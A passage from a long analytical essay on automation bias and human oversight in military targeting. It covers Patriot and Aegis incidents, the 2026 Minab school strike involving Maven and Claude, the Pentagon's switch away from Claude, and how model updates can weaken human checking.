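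The Patriot crew also had little evidence that the icon was wrong. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its own crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, but the inquiry thought it likely that the Tornado's equipment had lost power, in which case the codes might not have helped. If the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they believed that a missile was coming at them, and they had been trained to fire early and trust the system. Their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The incident is therefore a weaker example of automation bias than its reputation suggests, because the crew had reason to doubt the icon only if they knew how it could be wrong.

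The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, several of which had nothing to do with the Patriot crew. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that the Tornado met them when it began descending to land. US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), blamed the failed IFF equipment and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed those rules as a contributory factor.

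Public accounts give much less detail about the F/A-18, which the system misidentified as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, still judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. Crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. But there were also some 41,000 coalition flights, and when real targets are so few, even a tiny error rate can make a large share of engagements wrong. Crews fired at fewer than one friendly flight in 20,000, yet two of their 11 engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

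The two kinds of warning also had different records. When the system classified a target as a ballistic missile and the crew fired, the classification was right nine times out of ten. The only target crews fired at after the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado aircraft. One case can't establish an error rate, but a crew that knew only Patriot's overall record would have had no reason to treat this warning with more suspicion than the other.

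### An untested assumption about the operators

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar did not share information well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

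That helps only if operators can use the control well. Hawley's team began its work after the general commanding Fort Bliss, the Army's air defence centre, complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation" and asked how it had come about. They found that tests before the war had already shown Patriot misclassifying targets. Its developers assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could. Training and operating procedures didn't include warnings about the problem, so operators weren't told what to look for.

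Training made matters worse. The Army's own inquiry criticised the use of "rote drills", and Hawley argues that crews mistook skill at these routines for readiness for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft. The Army had largely stopped practising this skill, so automation may not have been the only cause of its decline.

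After the war the Army tried out a larger command post for Patriot, similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. The test unit completed its scheduled training in 2005 and 2006 but did not reach the required performance. During the test, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common. Because the crews were poorly prepared, the result is weak evidence about whether the new command post was a good idea. It does suggest that an organisation can restructure a human check, and record that everyone has attended the training, without making the check work.

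### How the Navy runs Aegis

Aegis divides automatic identification into separate functions, which the crew can turn on individually or together. One sends IFF signals to aircraft in a chosen area, one assigns identities to radar tracks, and one removes false tracks caused by things like weather. Several qualified sailors normally help identify an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 1991 Navy training manual that warns sailors that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact.

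The most detailed public record of an Aegis crew at work is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which concerns the cruiser USS Vincennes. The captain had wide authority over how the ship fought. He issued its battle orders, could change who did what, and turned the key to fire its missiles.

On the way to the Persian Gulf in May 1988, the crew fired two practice missiles and went through three exercises on the rules for opening fire. In a mock attack near a busy air base in the Philippines, they had to pick out the attacking aircraft from ordinary traffic. The next day they reconstructed the exercise from the ship's display data and discussed it with Air Force and Marine Corps personnel. This was closer to the practice with feedback that Hawley wanted for Patriot crews than to a rote drill. However, the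 ship missed two of the usual exercises for the region because it deployed early.

The captain also tested an arrangement of his own, in which the officer he trusted most on air defence sat beside him. The crew practised it before they reached the Gulf. A less experienced officer took over the post that normally coordinated the ship's air defence. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, concluded in hindsight that the change had removed a double check on reports about aircraft.

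### What Vincennes showed and what its crew believed

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

Writers on automation bias draw opposite lessons from this, and the investigation doesn't support either version of events. Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with a fighter icon and that the crew deferred to it. Kahn and colleagues write in their West Point paper that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. They cite the 2024 Georgetown report, which makes the same claim.

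| | Aegis data just before launch | The ship's report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | Not determined | F-14 fighter |
| IFF code | Mode III, 6760 | Mode II, 1100 |
| Altitude | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |

Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Its radar operators could not tell how large a contact was, so they did not have the evidence Crootof says they ignored, which was that a fighter is half the size of an airliner. The system also did not identify the aircraft as civilian. Airliners use Mode III codes, but military aircraft can too, and Iranian military aircraft had used them.

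The crew applied both labels. An operator following a standing rule assigned the first, "unknown, assumed enemy". The F-14 label followed when the sailor supervising identification saw a Mode II code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s and announced a possible F-14. Someone else then typed the tag onto the large display. The code had appeared on a separate indicator that did not automatically follow the aircraft an operator had selected. The indicator stayed pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds, and probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. Aegis never linked the code to Flight 655. The crew did trust a machine's reading too much here, but the reading was of the wrong aircraft.

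The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. A petty officer convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 kept calling out that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Medical experts suggested that under stress he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. The captain's air defence adviser passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues. The large display the captain was watching could not show altitude in real time. The figure of 7,800 feet was a real reading, but it was taken 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the aircraft was falling.

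The people who mattered most trusted other people and did not look at the data, so the crew neither followed a wrong recommendation from Aegis nor considered and rejected a right one. Kahn and colleagues are closer to the truth in one respect, because the investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this because he thought the captain would have treated any unidentified aircraft the same way if it came from that airfield, flew towards the ship and ignored warnings. Crist thought the report of a descent may have been decisive.

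The 17 positions in Vincennes's main air defence team did not amount to 17 independent checks. Three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, and Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. One officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the aircraft remained labelled as an F-14. On USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two sailors took the aircraft for an airliner and the captain judged it no threat, but Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying straight at it.

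The crew's version was also the first the public heard. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe initially said the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. The investigators could correct this because Aegis had recorded its data second by second. They recommended showing altitude on the large display and making the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft. They also wanted missile exercises to include drones that flew like airliners and sent civilian codes, so that crews could practise telling airliners from hostile aircraft.

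### How far the comparison goes

None of this shows that the Navy's approach is safer than the Army's. Kahn and colleagues don't say how often Aegis crews have had to make such decisions or how many friendly aircraft were nearby, so their report can't give failure rates for the two services. It dates from November 2024, so it doesn't cover later events.

The two services also had different jobs. Patriot's role in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, with permission to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Two people in a van ran each engagement. A cruiser has a much larger team and must deal with ships as well as aircraft. The Navy's scepticism about its equipment also has limits. The same 1991 manual says that if time is short and the right IFF reply doesn't come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew applying that rule to the silent Tornado might well have fired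 too.

The comparison shows that organisations with similar technology can still choose how to run it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the main risks of such weapons are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Patriot's overly broad criteria for identifying missiles and the lack of altitude on Vincennes' large display support this. But the Army could have loaded the missing IFF codes, taught crews about known misclassifications and changed the default mode without building a new system.

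Less human control is sometimes the better choice, even for the Navy. During catapult launches, a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely, and the F/A-18 flight manual quoted by Kahn says that the pilot should "attempt to remain out of the loop". Less human control may also be better for a Patriot battery facing a mass missile attack, since its crew would have no time to examine each target. That reasoning doesn't apply when more than a thousand friendly flights pass over the same battery each day. The best setting can therefore change during a single war, and someone has to monitor whether it has changed.

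## The Minab school strike and the checks that were skipped

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The site had been part of a naval base, and the US military had about ten years to notice that it had become a school, whereas a Patriot crew in 2003 had at most a minute to work out what was flying towards it. American commanders had AI software to help them plan strikes, and Pentagon policy required people to select every target. Much of the argument since has been about whether to blame the software or the people.

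### What is known about the strike

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. Officers at Central Command (CENTCOM), which was running the war, had worked out the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that labelled the school building as a military target. The school was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of the navy's base. A video verified by the newspaper shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base on the day of the strike, and Just Security notes that only the United States is known to have used Tomahawks in this war.

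The US government has been slow to accept this. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters, 2026). An officer from outside CENTCOM reportedly submitted the full investigation in April. Common Dreams reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026), and EconoTimes reported that it was still unpublished on 23 October (*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Most of the detail therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have been protecting their own agencies.

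Counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, reports at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded, and a UN mission also counted 157 dead. Iranian officials have said at least 175 people died, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 of them children. The sources disagree most about the number of children. In July, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, citing reports of about 120 children among at least 175 dead.

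### From target list to order

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) breaks the targeting process into six steps, following an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. Other reports describe the checks people were supposed to make. The New York Times covers those on incoming intelligence. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the legal scrutiny and a final check of each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

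| Step | Who does it | Check on what the target is |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for options | Commander | None |
| List possible targets and places not to strike | Intelligence staff | Verify DIA data, comparing old data with newer satellite images |
| Match targets with weapons | "Weaponeer" | None described |
| Advise on the consequences of a strike | Lawyer | Scrutiny of the target list |
| Turn the list into a war plan | Planners | None described |
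| Write orders for the units that will fire | Operations staff | Last look at each target before the strike |

Only the intelligence staff start by asking what a building is, and everyone after them relies on their answer. If a lawyer is told that a building is a naval facility, the lawyer will give advice about striking a naval facility, and that advice may be sound for such a target. An error therefore stays in the list unless somebody goes back to the evidence.

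The military has a procedure called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting procedure.

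### What Maven and Claude did

The dispute centres on the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to sort through drone video. It now combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and military databases on one screen. It can suggest targets, match them with weapons and assess the damage afterwards. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it replaced "eight or nine systems". A commander can choose a target and then the forces to strike it by clicking on the screen.

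Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside Maven. Defense One describes it as an add-on that made the rest of Maven easier to use and did not recommend targets. The New York Times also reports that Claude did not directly create targets, but says it worked with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarised documents. Klare, however, writes that commanders could use Maven and Claude together to generate lists of targets and rank them by importance. The Decoder says that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

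Some of this disagreement may be about wording, since a journalist can easily credit Claude with something that Maven's older components did. A model that only summarises documents can also affect a decision if it leaves out the sentence that matters. But none of these accounts shows that Claude handled the file on the school. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from supplying it.)

Maven's part is also disputed. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Albergotti's sources thought it more likely that the compound was already on a list the military had built up over decades. Both accounts could be true, because Maven draws on the DIA's databases. If a database listed the school as a naval building, Maven could have recommended it without any fault in its software. An officer who saw the same label in the database and in Maven would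 then not have had independent confirmation that it was correct.

### How the school stayed on the list

Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that a fence separated the school from the base by 2016. The watchtowers were gone, the school had three public entrances, and someone had painted a sports field on the asphalt. The DIA apparently missed these changes or failed to record them where they were needed. Iran's navy had not been among the agency's priorities, which included Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

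A former DIA analyst described a much larger backlog in a Sky documentary, as reported by Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*. He said internal rules required analysts to revalidate each fully developed target every three to five years, but records went without review for years and senior staff accepted this. He also said that Iran alone had hundreds of thousands of potential targets, few of them ever fully developed. If there were 200,000, reviewing all of them every five years would mean about 110 a day, including weekends. Some backlog was likely, which makes it more important that commanders know which records are old.

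In 2019, one analyst noticed that the site had changed from a naval facility into a school. According to The Decoder, the analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the site several more times, but nobody updated the database. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedure exists for reviewing a target after an analyst raises a concern.

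An analyst looked at the evidence and found the error, so in that narrow sense the human check worked. If the DIA had measured its catch rate by counting analysts' notes, Minab would have counted as a success. In Beck and colleagues' study, participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct any figure they flagged. At Minab, the analyst flagged the error but was not responsible for correcting it, and perhaps no one was.

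Commanders had another chance to check the intelligence just before the war. According to Common Dreams, CNN reported in July that senior commanders had received warnings that the intelligence behind proposed targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of CNN's three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", because they wanted to supply targets quickly at the start of the war. The sources told CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

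These warnings concerned only the age of the intelligence and did not identify the school. Many of the records they covered were probably still right, since naval bases are seldom converted into schools, and a commander who had seen many such alerts may have learned to treat them as routine. But a record of a fixed site is easy to recheck, and the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that the law requires an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. It is hard to argue that rechecking a building was infeasible in those weeks.

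The Pentagon had also cut the staff responsible for reducing civilian harm. According to Crootof, it hired about 166 of them after 2022 and eliminated their positions under Hegseth. More exact figures come from Bloomberg's September report on the unreleased investigation, as summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. The cuts removed about 90% of such staff and left fewer than 20 across the department, which fits Crootof's figure. CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. A full team would have been looking for schools, though it might still have missed this one.

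### How much time there was for each target

Critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI-assisted targeting may outpace human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Published strike totals give some idea of the pace. The first row below comes from Bloomberg, as cited by Erfan, the second from Woodcock and Dorsey, and the third from a White House count cited by Klare.

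| Period | Targets struck | Average time between targets |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | Under 87 seconds |
| First 96 hours | About 5,000 | 69 seconds |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | Just over 4 minutes |

The last column doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target, because many people can work at once and staff had prepared much of the list long before the war. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the agency that supplies satellite images have "dozens, even hundreds" of analysts at the military's regional commands. No report gives the number who reviewed targets in Iran, so nobody outside the military can calculate the time spent on each one.

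The civilian-harm team is the only group whose size is known. If it had tried to review 1,000 targets in the 48 hours before the first strikes, its one remaining member, working without sleep, would have had just under three minutes for each. The original ten could have spent almost half an hour on each. Albergotti writes that an internet search could have revealed the Minab school, so even three minutes might have been enough to find it. But three minutes is too short to resolve a doubt, and a reviewer who starts to investigate one target falls behind on the rest.

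Lack of time alone doesn't explain the failure, because the school had been on record as a military site for about a decade and analysts had reviewed it repeatedly when there was no war. Defense One infers from the strike that Maven moved targets along faster than people could verify them, which may be true of the final days. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* says that officials reportedly added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war, and Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut hours of work on proposed lists to minutes.

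The information reviewers had also mattered. Albergotti notes that someone with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But according to Bloomberg, a satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls and a football pitch. If both reports are right, even the old imagery may have shown signs of civilian use, and more time would have helped a reviewer who was looking for them.

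Reports about the Israeli military describe much shorter reviews. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system that marked residents of Gaza as suspected militants. Anonymous intelligence officers told him they often spent about 20 seconds on each person it marked before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The military disputed this account, describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

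If the officers' account is accurate, the check could catch only a woman marked by mistake and would miss every male civilian. Giving an officer two minutes to confirm that a target was male would have been no better. At Minab, the error was in an old record of a building, and the useful check would have been to compare that record with a recent photograph. In both cases, the time available matters less than whether the reviewer uses it to look at evidence that could prove the target wrong.

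### Human error and overreliance

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they considered a common human mistake in wartime. Albergotti's sources agreed, and he argues that AI would probably have avoided it, because software could have compared the images or found the school online. Six months later, according to Bloomberg, officials involved in the investigation listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and staffing cuts.

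These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because relying too much on software is itself a human error. Someone can fail to update a record in 2019, and someone else can wrongly expect a computer to catch the omission in 2026. Albergotti's point that AI could have found the school is also compatible with overreliance. A system that can find errors doesn't help if nobody has set it up to check for them, and staff who know what it can do may assume that somebody has.

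The main disagreement is over whether the strike would have happened without Maven. There is a good case that it would have. In 1999, the CIA used old maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting strike hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people. The planners trusted another agency's label, much as CENTCOM's officers seem to have trusted the DIA's, and no AI was involved. Crootof cites research attributing half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. She argues that the problem is the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, whether or not it includes AI.

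The best evidence for overreliance is Bloomberg's report that some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If they took the absence of a flag to mean the record was sound, they made an omission error. But the reports don't establish automation bias, because some of these people might have skipped the check even without Maven, as the planners did in 1999.

According to CNN's report, software did warn commanders that the intelligence was old, and they overrode the warning. People who ignore a correct automated warning are not deferring to automation. The two reports can still both be true, since the warnings may have come from a different part of the system, and the commanders who waived the recheck may not have been the staff who relied on Maven. A commander might also waive a check more readily if they believed Maven would catch any serious problem. That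 would be overreliance, but CNN's sources mentioned only haste.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company has an interest in saying so, but if that was the arrangement, some staff were counting on a check that nobody had agreed to provide. There is no sign that anybody tested this assumption before the war, as was also the case with Patriot, whose developers counted on operators to catch its mistakes.

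So Maven probably did not create the error, but it may have made people less likely to find it. Woodcock and Dorsey argue roughly this, saying that AI sped up the use of faulty intelligence and left fewer opportunities to verify it. How much this mattered at Minab depends on details the Pentagon has not released, such as which warnings appeared, who dismissed them and what those people could see at the time. If Maven keeps records like those Aegis kept on USS Vincennes, they would be more useful than officials' recollections.

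### What CENTCOM changed

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. CENTCOM has also added more public information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

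A tool that compares an old record with a current map or photograph should catch some errors like the one at Minab, and could check every target on a list. However, Maven still cannot correct the official database, so a person has to act on what it finds. Commanders could also dismiss the tool's warnings, as they reportedly dismissed earlier ones. A rule requiring a named officer to recheck any target with outdated intelligence before it goes forward would address that problem more directly. No such rule appears in any published account.

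The changes also give staff a better reason to rely on Maven. Before the strike, people who expected it to flag outdated intelligence were apparently wrong. Now that it often will, staff may look less closely at targets it doesn't flag. CENTCOM could test whether this happens by putting a few outdated records into an exercise, including some that Maven is known to miss, and counting how many its staff catch.

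Learning from the strike itself has been slower. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although this information could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. They also said the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. A US official disputed that this mattered, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Even so, for months after the strike, many people approving targets may have known little more about what went wrong at Minab than they could read in the press.

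## Replacing Claude at the Pentagon, and why the risk survives a change of model

On 3 March 2026, three days after the Minab strike, Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Reuters reported that this barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Anthropic's products after a six-month phase-out. The dispute began before the war with Iran and was mainly about what the military could use Claude for.

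### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of US citizens or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed to use it for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

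Many staff thought Claude was better than the alternatives and were slow to give it up. Some went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Developers had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to build many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

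In the end, the change took about seven months. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that Maven had moved to other models "months ago" and that about 90% of the classified work had now moved as well. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in an article republished by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

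The courts may yet reverse this. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that a federal judge in California ruled against one of the designations in August. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, report that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it. If Anthropic wins, staff could have to change models a second time, returning to Claude but in a version they haven't used before.

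### Two different worries about dependence

Lauren Kahn worked on both the West Point study and the comparison of Patriot with Aegis. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, she worries that the change will bring "a slightly heightened risk of automation bias in the early stages". The magazine explains that people who use a model for months learn which of its answers need a second look. After the change, they keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. This affects the heaviest users most, because they know Claude's weaknesses best.

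Even a diligent analyst can miss errors after a change of model. Suppose the analyst has learned that the old model often garbles dates but gets place names right. The analyst will check every date in the new model's summaries but may accept a wrong place name without checking it, although nothing in the new model's record justifies that trust.

After the US raid on Venezuela in January, Michael had a different worry, that Claude might go down or refuse a request in the middle of an operation. He wanted several suppliers, saying "I need redundancy" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). In September he said that relying on one model had been a mistake even apart from the dispute.

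A second supplier solves that problem, because the military can switch to another company's model if one stops working or falls behind. But an officer who accepts Claude's summary without opening the underlying reports can do the same with ChatGPT's. Michael also feared that a rogue developer might "poison the model". A second model could help expose this, but only if somebody compares the two models' answers, and having two suppliers doesn't ensure that anyone will.

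Emelia Probasco, who also co-wrote the Patriot and Aegis report, published an essay in Foreign Affairs in August. According to CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), the essay examines how the Pentagon's growing use of AI in operations and training could affect military decision-making and human judgement. That question applies whichever company supplies the model.

### Workload, incentives and trust

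Most of the pressures on a checker come from the job rather than the model. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior military official says that commanders use up their prepared targets about two weeks into a conflict and then demand new ones quickly. A new model doesn't reduce that demand, and a faster one may add to the checkers' work. Michael said Maven's users had found xAI's Grok "way faster" than Claude or ChatGPT. If a model produces twice as many summaries an hour for the same number of checkers, they have half as much time to check each one.

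Managers also reward using AI more visibly than checking it. One US official told Vincent that staff may not bring work into the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The aim was to make people learn the tools, which is sensible, but the official mentioned no similar rule about looking at the evidence. The remark came up in a discussion of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, so it may not describe the people who review targets. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that GenAI.mil offered Google's Gemini before adding ChatGPT and Grok. Staff could satisfy the official's rule with any of the three.

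Habits also survive a change of model. Someone who stopped opening source documents because Claude's summaries were nearly always right has no reason to start again unless they notice the new model making a mistake. Changing models also doesn't restore any skills lost over years of relying on software. The weeks of searching data in Excel may have given some staff useful practice, although the official who described that work to Reuters considered the whole change wasteful.

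It is harder to say how much trust carries over from one model to the next. An IT contractor told Reuters that Pentagon IT staff hated the ban because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI", which suggests that some of the operators' comfort was with AI in general. There is also some laboratory evidence that trust carries over. In *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, David Keller and Stephen Rice (2010) had volunteers work with more than one automated aid at once. The volunteers tended to treat the aids as a single system, so the reliability of one affected how they used another. But they used those aids side by side, whereas the Pentagon replaced one model with another and told everybody.

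Trust could also fall. Staff who think Claude is the best model may distrust its successor at first, which would protect them from some errors but also make them reject some right answers. Michael says instead that Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". He has an interest in saying so, and people can like a tool for its speed or style without knowing how accurate it is. The Pentagon's approval may also raise trust for the wrong reason. The West Point cadets relied more on an adviser described as well tested, and officers might interpret "certified for classified networks" the same way, although a security certification is little evidence of how often a model misreads a report.

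Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects its users' judgement. Without a measurement from before March, nobody can tell whether staff now accept more or fewer wrong outputs than they did with Claude.

### When a better model makes the check worse

Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied the problem of outdated knowledge in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. In an online game, players repeatedly decided whether to accept an AI system's recommendation, and learned when it tended to fail by seeing the results. Partway through, the researchers replaced the system with a more accurate one. If the new system made errors in cases where players had learned to trust the old one, the players and the system together did worse than before the update.

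Bansal and colleagues also trained models on real data about reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, and then retrained them on more data. The retrained models were more accurate overall but got some cases wrong that the earlier ones had got right. Ordinary training does not discourage this, because it penalizes new and old errors equally. When the researchers added an extra penalty for new errors, they often got a much more compatible model with a small loss of accuracy. A company can add this penalty when it updates its own model, but this is much harder to do when the buyer switches to another company's model.

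Compatibility, in their sense, is the share of the old model's right answers that the new one keeps:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

An invented example shows why compatibility matters. Of 1,000 cases, the old model gets 900 right and the new one 950. Both get the same 870 right, so compatibility is 870/900, or 96.7%. The new model avoids 80 of the old model's 100 errors, repeats 20 and makes 30 new ones. Suppose the checkers know the old model well, and catch 80% of errors on the kinds of case where it was weak but only 20% elsewhere.

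| | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| New model, where the old one was also wrong | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| New model, where the old one was right | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| New model, total | 50 | 22 | 28 |

The new model makes half as many errors, but 28 now get past the checkers, up from 20. The catch rate has fallen from 80% to 44% even though the checkers are working as hard as before. For fewer errors to get through than with the old model, the new one could make at most 16 errors that the old model didn't make, which means a compatibility of about 98%. A buyer who saw only the two accuracy figures, 90% and 95%, couldn't tell whether the new model met that threshold.

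The checkers may also keep distrusting answers that are now correct. The new model is right on 80 cases that the old one got wrong, and a checker who overrides it on those cases out of habit adds errors that the table doesn't include.

However, the example assumes very good checkers. With the other numbers unchanged, missed errors rise only if staff used to catch more than 70% of the old model's mistakes. Shaw and Nave's participants, the physicians using CORA and even the very experienced radiologists were each right less than half the time when the AI was wrong. If the checkers had caught 40% of the old model's errors and 20% of the others, missed errors would have fallen from 60 to 36. So a clearly more accurate model is probably still an improvement for most organisations, but one whose staff had become very good at catching the old model's errors could be worse off.

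It is unknown whether the Pentagon's staff were that good. The players in Bansal and colleagues' study could learn a fairly simple pattern of failure because they saw results promptly. A language model's failures are harder to predict, and an intelligence analyst may never find out which summaries were wrong. Some CENTCOM staff apparently believed that Maven flagged outdated intelligence, which it didn't. Staff who misunderstood the old system in this way have less knowledge to lose when it is replaced. It is also unclear whether the new models are more accurate at this work, since the Pentagon has published no comparison.

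Checkers would eventually learn the new model's weaknesses, but perhaps slowly. In the example, they notice only six of the 30 new errors in 1,000 cases. Someone who handles 20 cases a day would need 50 working days to notice those six, and might not recognise a pattern in them.

### Changes that users don't notice

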